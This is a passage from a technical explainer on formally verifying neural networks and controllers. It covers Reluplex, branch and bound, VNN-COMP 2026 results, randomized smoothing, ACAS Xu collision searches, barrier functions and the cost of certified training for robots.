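which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The requirement holds everywhere in the box.

For robust safety over an operating range, the box has to include the attacker's changes, as with ACAS Xu's property 3. If the attacker can shift each reading by up to e, the lowest possible x₂ is 0.1 − e and the lowest y is 0.2 − 2e, so the requirement holds only if e is at most 0.05. An attacker who can shift the readings by 0.1 can bring both x₂ and y down to 0, even though the network is safe over the whole range without an attacker.

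### Linear relaxation and case splitting

That proof was easy because neither ReLU could switch between its two modes. Suppose x₁ now lies between 0.1 and 0.5, with x₂ still between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays positive, but x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.4. No single linear formula describes h₂ over this range, because it equals x₁ − x₂ when that difference is positive and zero otherwise.

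Linear relaxation replaces such a ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its range, which are 0 at −0.2 and 0.4 at 0.4:

h₂ ≤ ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2).

Since y = x₁ + x₂ − h₂, this gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) = ⅓x₁ + 5⁄3 x₂ − 2⁄15.

The right-hand side is lowest, at about 0.067, when both inputs are 0.1. At that point the upper line allows h₂ to be 0.133, although its actual value is 0. The verifier therefore still cannot prove that y is at least 0.1, even though y never falls below 0.2.

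Case splitting removes the error by treating the two modes separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.2. The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds in the whole box.

Branch and bound applies relaxation and splitting in turn:

1. Compute linear bounds for the current case.
2. If the bounds prove the requirement, discard the case.
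3. Otherwise, look for an input in this case that violates the requirement, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is none to be found, split the case in two and return to step 1 with each half.

For ReLU networks, this method is complete in principle, because once the verifier has split every undecided ReLU, only linear cases remain, which it can solve exactly. But each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 ReLUs, like those of ACAS Xu, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. The method is practical only when good bounds let the verifier discard most cases early.

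A verifier can also split an input's range, which works well for networks with few inputs. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.3 makes the upper half easy, since x₁ is never smaller than x₂ there. In the lower half, the upper line fits more closely, and the lower bound on y rises from 0.067 to exactly 0.1, the minimum required.

### How Reluplex puts off splitting

Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

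1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the logical operation "or". By combining such pieces, one can turn any puzzle of a notoriously hard type, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly too.

Reluplex tries to avoid splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Take a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1:

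1. Every value starts at 0, which is too low for the output. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs' outputs, so Reluplex raises the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5.
3. The input of that ReLU is still 0, which doesn't match its output. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and x has to follow.
4. The input of ReLU(−x) becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be, so all the values now agree.

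Reluplex has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting any ReLUs. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It also keeps narrowing the possible range of each variable, and once a ReLU's input can no longer change sign, it fixes that ReLU in one mode. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

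Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours for each. Two solvers answered none and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. They then ran it on the ten ACAS Xu properties:

| Property | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
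| 2 | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| 3 | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4 | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5 | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7 | Timed out on 1 network | – | – |
| 8 | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours | 227,002 |
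| 10 | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

In total, the runs produced 130 proofs, 36 reported violations and five timeouts, and took about ten days of computing, excluding the timeouts. A rounding bug probably accounts for two of the violations of property 2. The time depended heavily on the size of the box. Property 3, which covers only intruders directly ahead, took about 11 minutes per network, while property 1, which covers intruders in any direction, took 2.7 hours per proof.

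The local robustness tests show the same effect more clearly, because only the size of the box changed. At one of the five test points, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same for every permitted change:

| Largest permitted change to each input | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

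Making the limit ten times larger made the proof take about 2,400 times longer. Finding a violation can be much quicker than proving that none exists. At another point, Reluplex found a violation within 24 seconds at a limit of 0.05 but needed 609 seconds for a proof at 0.025. A tester can estimate how much change the network withstands at a given point by repeatedly halving the gap between a limit that fails and one that holds.

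### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Verifiers have become far faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks. The previous year's competition had seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, often around 100 seconds.

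The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in 47. The problems included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The three tools ran on servers with a graphics processor, so the comparison with Reluplex reflects hardware as well as algorithms.

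The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It adjusts the slope of the line below each ReLU to make the bounds as tight as possible. It settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. To see how much such refinements help, one of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It settled 46%, although some of its answers elsewhere were wrong.

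The 94% figure measures the tools' progress on a particular set of problems, not the share of networks that can be verified. The entrants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and the developers chose their own tools' settings. Some proposers also removed easy problems. For instance, the benchmark for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, leaves out images that plain linear bounds can handle.

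The sizes of the networks need careful reading too:

| Benchmark | Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising an aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TLL Verify Bench | None; built to test verifiers | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | Drawing a vehicle at a given distance, then estimating the distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
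| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Classifying road signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| ViT | Classifying small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200, or all 200 if one tool's claims are right |

Parameter count alone overstates what a verifier can do. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs vary: the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verifier can split five ranges many times, much as it does for ACAS Xu. The ViT networks are about a thousandth of that size, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 verification problems unresolved, even though each pixel value could change by only 1/255. All 3,072 of their inputs vary, and they are transformers,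 which use more complicated functions than ReLU.

How far each input varies matters as much as how many inputs vary. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network with up to 7.4 million parameters must recognise an object while the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the camera moves only by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In some of the 18 VGGNet16 problems, only one pixel changes.

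For a road-sign camera, the traffic-sign benchmark is the most relevant and the least encouraging. Its three networks classify up to 96% of ordinary German signs correctly. The problems are to determine whether the labels of nine photographs stay the same under changes of 1 to 15 to every pixel value. None of the 13 tools proved robustness in any of the 45 problems. The best tool found violations in 36, and nine remained open. Any wrong label counts as a violation, so the results don't show how many of the violations would make a car drive past a stop sign.

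The safeNLP benchmark is closer to a safety specification. Its two small networks flag certain messages to a chatbot, such as medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The proposers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The network must flag every point in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems and found violations in 662, or 61%. A proof covers every rewording the proposers generated. A violation is harder to interpret, because many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

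The 2026 contest also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, in which one requirement can refer to several networks or to several runs of the same network. Global robustness is one such requirement.

### When the proof is wrong

A verifier can report that a requirement holds when the network violates it. One cause is rounding, because most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to a limited precision. In the hand-worked example, splitting x₁ at 0.3 gave a lower bound of exactly 0.1, so a rounding error in the last digit could change whether the proof succeeds.

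Reluplex can need millions of steps for a large network, and each step introduces a small rounding error. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this check raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic would guarantee it, but is usually at least ten times slower.

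Rounding also makes violations harder to confirm. Earlier VNN-COMP contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specified limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for an input just outside the box. From 2026, the input must lie exactly within the box, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims to have proved the requirement.

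Even this check applies only to the organisers' software. Ladner and colleagues point out that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the chip in a car will round numbers differently from that software. Rounding is less likely to break a requirement proved with a margin than one that only just holds.

Bugs are the other common cause, and they can go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer to most problems. A wrong proof comes to light only if another tool finds a violation. The developers of α,β-CROWN therefore created SoundnessBench, whose networks contain planted counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks rarely find. In the 2026 contest it had 60 problems:

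| Tool | Claimed proofs | Violations found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Five tools each proved 14 requirements, which suggests that 14 of the requirements hold and 46 are violated. CORA found none of the planted violations, but it never reported a violated requirement as holding, which is all that soundness requires.

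Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, turned into networks by a construction similar to the one Katz and colleagues used. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers on it and CORA gave one. The count includes reported violations whose counterexample was missing or failed the check, so an incorrect answer is not always a wrong proof. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties over the whole main track, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

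Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It finished second overall with no incorrect answers. This is a good record, but testing cannot rule out bugs in the verifier.

The contest's scoring leaves room for claims that fall short of proof. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one costs 150, and "unknown" scores zero. If a tool is right with probability q, answering pays off on average when

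10q − 150(1 − q) > 0,

that is, when q is above 93.75%. One wrong answer in 20 would still be profitable, although nobody would approve an aircraft on those terms. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and answers "unsat" if the range it has seen excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest nevertheless credited it with verifying 115 ACAS Xu problems. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

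The ViT results show how hard such claims can be to check. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. However, it finished tenth overall and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The proposers had removed images for which a strong PGD attack found an adversarial example, so a tool that returned "unsat" every time would probably have scored just as well. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the contest provides little evidence either way.

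The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Until that is standard practice, a buyer can ask for results from two independently written verifiers and for each tool's record on problems with known answers.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the network computes its outputs. In the first hand-worked example, y equals 2x₂ throughout the box. A network that computed ReLU(2x₂) directly would give the same outputs, and simple interval bounds would immediately place them between 0.2 and 0.6. Certified training steers networks towards forms like this, for which bounds that are quick to compute are also tight.

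It does so by changing the loss. Adversarial training finds a bad input by running an attack, so it may underestimate the worst case. Certified training uses interval bounds, which can never underestimate the worst case but often exaggerate it:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from bounds.

Training only on the computed loss tends to make a network overcautious and inaccurate. A method called MTL-IBP therefore uses a weighted mixture of the two losses. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained in this way. For each one, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images:

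| Photographs | Limit per pixel value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct under attack | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
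| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At a limit of 8/255, the standard network misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs, even with only ten kinds of object to choose from. Addepalli and colleagues reported 81% accuracy on unaltered photographs for an adversarially trained network at the same limit. Because the two networks have different designs, the gap of 24 percentage points is only a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a network provable, but it is large enough to matter for safety. A sign-reading camera that misread 43% of ordinary signs would often violate its safety specification even without an attacker.

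At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network was verified as robust on fewer images than the standard one (60.3% against 66.0%), but this may be because it is harder to verify. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wide network's images. If all of those were in fact robust, its true figure would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. Over all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, which used nearly 35 days of computing.

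All these percentages count any change of label as a failure. If a safety specification permits several labels, developers can train for that requirement directly, as Zhang and Evans did with their cost matrix. They then give up accuracy only to prevent the errors that the specification forbids.

### Randomized smoothing

The verifiers described so far must analyse every calculation inside a network, which limits how large the network can be. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed a guarantee that needs only the network's output labels. They make many copies of an image, add random noise to every pixel value in each copy and use the network to label them all. The resulting smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

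The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. That label cannot change as long as the Euclidean length of the attacker's alteration is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99 it equals 2.326, because 99% of normally distributed values are below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. R falls to 0.64 for p = 0.9 and to zero for p = 0.5.

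The formula comes from the worst case, where the winning label's region ends at a flat boundary, because boundaries of any other shape are no easier to exploit. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary must be 2.326σ from the image. An attacker who moves the image straight towards it must cover that distance before half the copies fall on the far side and the label can lose its majority. Like the earlier guarantee, this one divides a safety margin by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p), and the noise ensures that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however steep the original network is.

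The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. If the developer later removes the noise to save time, the original network has no certificate.

The value of p is also an estimate, because nobody can try every noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and calculated a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If 99% of the copies receive the winning label, that limit is about 0.989 and R is just under 1.15. With only 1,000 copies, the limit would be about 0.976 and R would be 0.99. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a supplier who issues 10,000 should expect up to ten errors.

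Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images from ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs and 1,000 possible labels, against alterations of length up to 0.5. More noise increases R for a given p, but it also obscures the picture, which lowers both p and the accuracy.

A Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers only very small changes when they are spread over a whole image. The road-sign camera's images contain 120,000 numbers, so an even shift within that radius changes each number by less than 1/255. An attacker who shifts each number by 8/255 makes an alteration of length √120,000 × 8/255, or about 10.9, which is far outside the radius. The certificate is more useful against an attacker who changes a few pixel values a lot.

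The guarantee extends to a safety specification if the shares of all the safe labels are added together. Suppose the car may treat a stop sign as "stop" or "no entry", and the network labels 70% of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop", 29% "no entry" and 1% "80 km/h". With σ = 0.5, the certificate for the label "stop" uses p = 0.7 and has a radius of 0.26, while the certificate that the answer stays in the safe set uses p = 0.7 + 0.29 = 0.99 and has a radius of 1.16.

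The deployed system then has to count votes in the same way. If 30% of the copies are labelled "stop", 30% "no entry" and 40% "80 km/h", the most common label is the dangerous one, although 60% of the copies have safe labels. The car should therefore take a majority vote on whether to stop. For a numerical requirement such as y ≥ 0.1, the system can use the median of the noisy outputs, which is at least 0.1 whenever most of the outputs are.

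A car that relied on a single noisy copy would have much weaker protection. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an alteration of length 0.5 can reduce the chance of a safe answer to 91%.

Smoothing also certifies only the region around one input at a time, whereas a verifier such as Reluplex can check a box of inputs that spans a whole operating range. Anyone who covers a range with overlapping smoothing certificates has to allow for the chance that at least one of them is wrong.

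## Controllers whose decisions change what happens next

The verifiers in the annual contest check one pass through a network at a time. But a collision-avoidance system runs its network once a second, and each advisory changes where the aircraft will be at the next run. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, allows a turn in either direction when an intruder approaches head-on. A network that alternated between advising strong left and strong right turns every second would satisfy the property each time, while the aircraft kept flying towards the intruder.

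### Collisions under ideal conditions

Most research on the ACAS Xu networks concerned single-step properties of this kind. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole system prevents collisions. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is still unsafe, pilot delay and sensor noise can't be the cause.

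A collision here means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Bak and Tran worked backwards from such states. To keep the search finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The search then only has to run the networks on grid points, so their size and design don't matter:

1. Divide all possible collisions into cells. The coarsest grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, gives 1,267,200 of them.
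2. For each cell, calculate where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that earlier region, and discard those where the advisory would have been different.
4. Repeat from the points that remain. If none remain, this collision cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path to a collision.
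5. Replay the path on the original system, without rounding.

The search usually found a path in under a minute, and the original networks also produced collisions when Bak and Tran replayed the paths. They describe four:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear |
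| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the system keeps advising a right turn for a few seconds too long |
| 111 | 390 | Shortly before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right |

The second case is the most worrying. From the published starting positions, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned, but with the system's advice they came within 254 feet. In the fourth case, the advice switches just as the angle to the intruder wraps round from −π to π. The intruder has barely moved, but the network's angle input has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

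Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably than the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and another 150 million with an altitude difference. The first set contained about 1,700 collisions and the second about seven. The aircraft using the system was flying at 452 feet per second or slower in all of these collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

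Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed and they found the third collision in the table.

The successful proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to install that version. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet in that time. That is more than twice the width of the collision zone, so they could pass through the zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

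These collisions show that the system doesn't prevent all collisions within its operating range, even without an attacker. They don't show that it does more harm than good. Its developers judged it by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it over 1.5 million simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions. Also, no advice could protect a slow aircraft from a faster one whose pilot is trying to hit it.

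### Reachability with a false sensor

A verifier can also work forwards, by calculating every state the system could reach. This is called reachability analysis, and it can include an attacker who falsifies the sensor. As before, x is the true state, A(x) the perturbation set and f the network. F is the physics, which turns a state and a command into the next state. One step of the loop is

xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, f(x′ₖ)), with x′ₖ any reading in A(xₖ).

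The verifier handles whole sets of states at once:

1. Start with the set R of states the system may be in.
2. Make a copy of R and enlarge it to include every reading the attacker could produce.
3. Use bound propagation to find every command the network could give for those readings.
4. Apply the physics to each state in R, combined with each of those commands.
5. If the resulting set overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier can't prove safety. Otherwise, it becomes the new R and the cycle repeats.

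Step 4 uses the original R because a false reading doesn't move the vehicle.

Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall and must stay at least 1.5 metres away from it. At each step it measures the distance and moves forward by

ReLU(0.5 × reading − 1) metres,

which is half the way to a point 2 metres from the wall. It starts 8 to 10 metres away, and an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.4 metres.

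In the first step, the reading is between 7.6 and 10.4 metres, so the robot moves between 2.8 and 4.2 metres. Interval arithmetic subtracts the longest move from the nearest start, 8 − 4.2 = 3.8, and the shortest move from the farthest start, 10 − 2.8 = 7.2. The new set is 3.8 to 7.2 metres.

In the second step, the readings lie between 3.4 and 7.6, and the moves between 0.7 and 2.8. The nearest possible position is 3.8 − 2.8 = 1.0 and the farthest is 7.2 − 0.7 = 6.5. The set now includes distances below 1.5 metres, so the verifier cannot prove the requirement.

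The robot can't actually get that close. It makes a move of 4.2 metres only if the reading is 10.4, but from 8 metres away the attacker can produce at most 8.4, which gives a move of 3.2. Substituting the move into the physics keeps track of this. If e is the error in the reading, the next distance is

x − (0.5(x + e) − 1) = 0.5x + 1 − 0.5e.

| | Distances the robot can really reach | Interval arithmetic |
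|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 10 m | 8 to 10 m |
| After one step | 4.8 to 6.2 m | 3.8 to 7.2 m |
| After two steps | 3.2 to 4.3 m | 1.0 to 6.5 m |

The true set shrinks while the calculated one grows, and after two steps the calculated set is five times as wide. Each step starts from a set that is already too large and adds its own overestimate. In a proof about a single decision, overestimates can compound only inside the network, but in a closed loop they compound again at every step.

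Splitting the starting set gives tighter bounds. If the verifier treats starts from 8 to 9 metres and from 9 to 10 metres separately, the same interval arithmetic gives 2.0 to 5.25 and 2.25 to 5.5 metres after two steps. Both ranges are above 1.5, which proves the requirement for two steps. Longer runs need more splitting or a method that keeps the formulas. With a dozen state variables, splitting soon produces too many pieces to check.

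### Proofs that cover all future steps

A barrier function avoids simulating the steps one by one. It is a function B that gives each state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- For every x with B(x) ≤ 0 and every x′ in A(x): B(F(x, f(x′))) ≤ 0.

The third condition requires that no single step can take the system from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0, whichever permitted sensor error the attacker chooses. Since the system starts with B ≤ 0, it still has B ≤ 0 after every step and never reaches an unsafe state.

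For the robot, B(x) = 1.5 − x works. The first two conditions clearly hold. For the third, take any distance x of at least 1.5 metres. If the robot doesn't move, the distance stays the same. If it moves, the next distance is 0.5x + 1 − 0.5e. The smallest value this can take is 1.55, when x = 1.5 and e = 0.4, so the robot stays at least 1.5 metres away. This argument covers every future step, whereas the interval calculation failed after two.

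The same inequality gives the largest error the robot can tolerate. The next distance is at least 1.5 metres if 0.75 + 1 − 0.5e ≥ 1.5, so e can be at most 0.5 metres. With an error of 0.6 metres, a robot standing 1.5 metres away measures 2.1 metres, moves forward 5 centimetres and breaks the requirement.

A barrier function proves that something bad never happens, so a robot that never moves would also pass. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, proves that the system approaches its goal. It is a function V that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step:

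V(F(x, f(x′))) < V(x) for every x′ in A(x).

With a falsified sensor, this usually can't hold all the way to the goal. Let V be the robot's distance from the point 2 metres from the wall. While the robot is more than 0.4 metres short of that point, V after a step is at most 0.5V + 0.2, so the part of V above 0.4 at least halves with each step. Within 0.4 metres of it, the attacker can make the robot stop early. The proof guarantees that the robot gets arbitrarily close to the 0.4-metre zone, but not that it reaches the exact point.

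These functions are hard to find. For a real controller, researchers often train a second network to act as B or V and use a verifier to look for states where an inequality fails. Each inequality concerns only one step, so the overestimates don't accumulate. But if the search for a function fails, the controller may still be safe.

### Attacks that raise the reward

The robot tolerates an error of 0.5 metres and the attacker can produce only 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.1 metres. Training often removes such margins. In reinforcement learning, a controller, called a policy, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous behaviour and a limit on the expected total cost. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when an attacker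 slightly alters the observations of a policy trained this way.

Suppose the best policy within the cost limit earns 100 points. Any behaviour that earns 101 must exceed the limit, because otherwise it would have been the best policy. An attacker who alters the observations so that the policy earns 101 points has therefore forced a violation, even without knowing what the cost measures. Someone monitoring the reward for signs of trouble would see it improve. This reasoning holds if the policy is optimal and the permitted alterations are large enough to raise its reward.

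Liu and colleagues also show that when breaking the limit would bring more reward, the optimal policy uses up the whole cost allowance on average. The policy is like a car that must start braking by 20 metres and does so at exactly 20 metres, so any error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

A single false observation can cause harm long after the attack. If the attacker alters one observation by at most ε, the expected cost rises by no more than

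2Lε ( pC + γC/(1 − γ) ).

Here L limits how quickly the policy's choice of action changes with the observation, C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The discount γ makes later steps count slightly less. With a typical γ of 0.99, the second term is 99C and the first is at most C, so nearly all of the possible damage comes from the states that the wrong action leads to.

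Liu and colleagues tested simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. One rewarded the robots for running fast but imposed costs for exceeding a speed limit or leaving a track. The other rewarded them for running in a circle larger than the safe area. An existing attack changes the policy's action as much as possible, much as some image attacks try to produce any wrong label. It lowered the reward but often raised the cost very little, since a robot that moves badly may stay away from danger. Attacks that maximised the cost or the reward did far more harm.

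The defences differed in the same way. One trained the policy to keep its actions stable under altered observations, which is close to local robustness. The other trained it under the attack that maximises cost. The last column gives the cost under the attack that maximises reward:

| Task | Training | Reward without attack | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | Standard | 561 | 0.2 | 184 |
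| | For stable actions | 534 | 0 | 12 |
| | Against the cost attack | 506 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Four-legged robot, running | Standard | 703 | 1.3 | 121 |
| | For stable actions | 700 | 0.7 | 123 |
| | Against the cost attack | 615 | 0 | 5 |
| Car, circling | Standard | 447 | 1.3 | 89 |
| | For stable actions | 436 | 0.3 | 94 |
| | Against the cost attack | 270 | 0 | 9 |

Training for stable actions helped the running car but gave no protection in the other two cases. Training against the cost attack helped in all three, but the circling car lost 40% of its reward. As with any attack, the measured costs are only lower bounds on the worst case.

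The attack is also less stealthy than the theory suggests. It raised the standard policy's reward in four of the six combinations of robot and task but lowered it in the other two. The circling drone's reward fell from 707 to 122, a drop an operator would notice.

### Robots that became safer and less useful

The circling car lost reward, and *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tests how much performance a physical robot loses. It uses a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises the gestures that start and stop the robot. Another takes 541 distances from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven moves.

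The safety specification for the second network forbids any forward move when the scanner detects something within 20 centimetres in front of the robot. Lechner and colleagues used certified training with interval bounds to enforce it at three levels of strictness. At level 1, the rule applies only when three neighbouring laser rays detect the obstacle. At level 2, a single ray is enough, and level 3 extends this to scans in which the other rays reach up to 4 metres instead of 3.

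| Training | Correct moves on held-out data | Test scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network passed every scenario, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes. But Lechner and colleagues found an altered scan that made it output a command to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The certified networks were immune to this but worse at following the person.

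Their explanation is that a network that can't fit everything makes its errors where the training objective penalizes them less. Certified training lowers the worst error inside the forbidden region, so more errors occur outside it. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while moving forward near the border of that region.

The gesture network shows a similar loss from ordinary adversarial training. Over seven scenarios, the standard network and a network trained against changes of 1 step per pixel value each misread two gestures in a way that wrongly started or stopped the robot. A network trained against changes of 2 steps, which people can't see, made 18 such errors.

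A robot can fail a scenario without harming anyone, for example by stopping in a hallway. The specification also permits reversing regardless of what is behind the robot, so meeting it does not guarantee that the robot never hits anything. The test was small, with seven scenarios on one robot. Still, a supplier who reported only the certificate would leave out that the robot could not do its job at all at level 3.

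In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 models to see whether larger networks and newer training methods had solved the problem. In a driving simulator, most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks trained against large perturbations drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data. This matters for safety because a car is much more likely to encounter these conditions than an attacker.

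For the laser-guided robot, larger networks improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. None of the certified networks reached the 80% accuracy that earlier tests suggested the robot needs.

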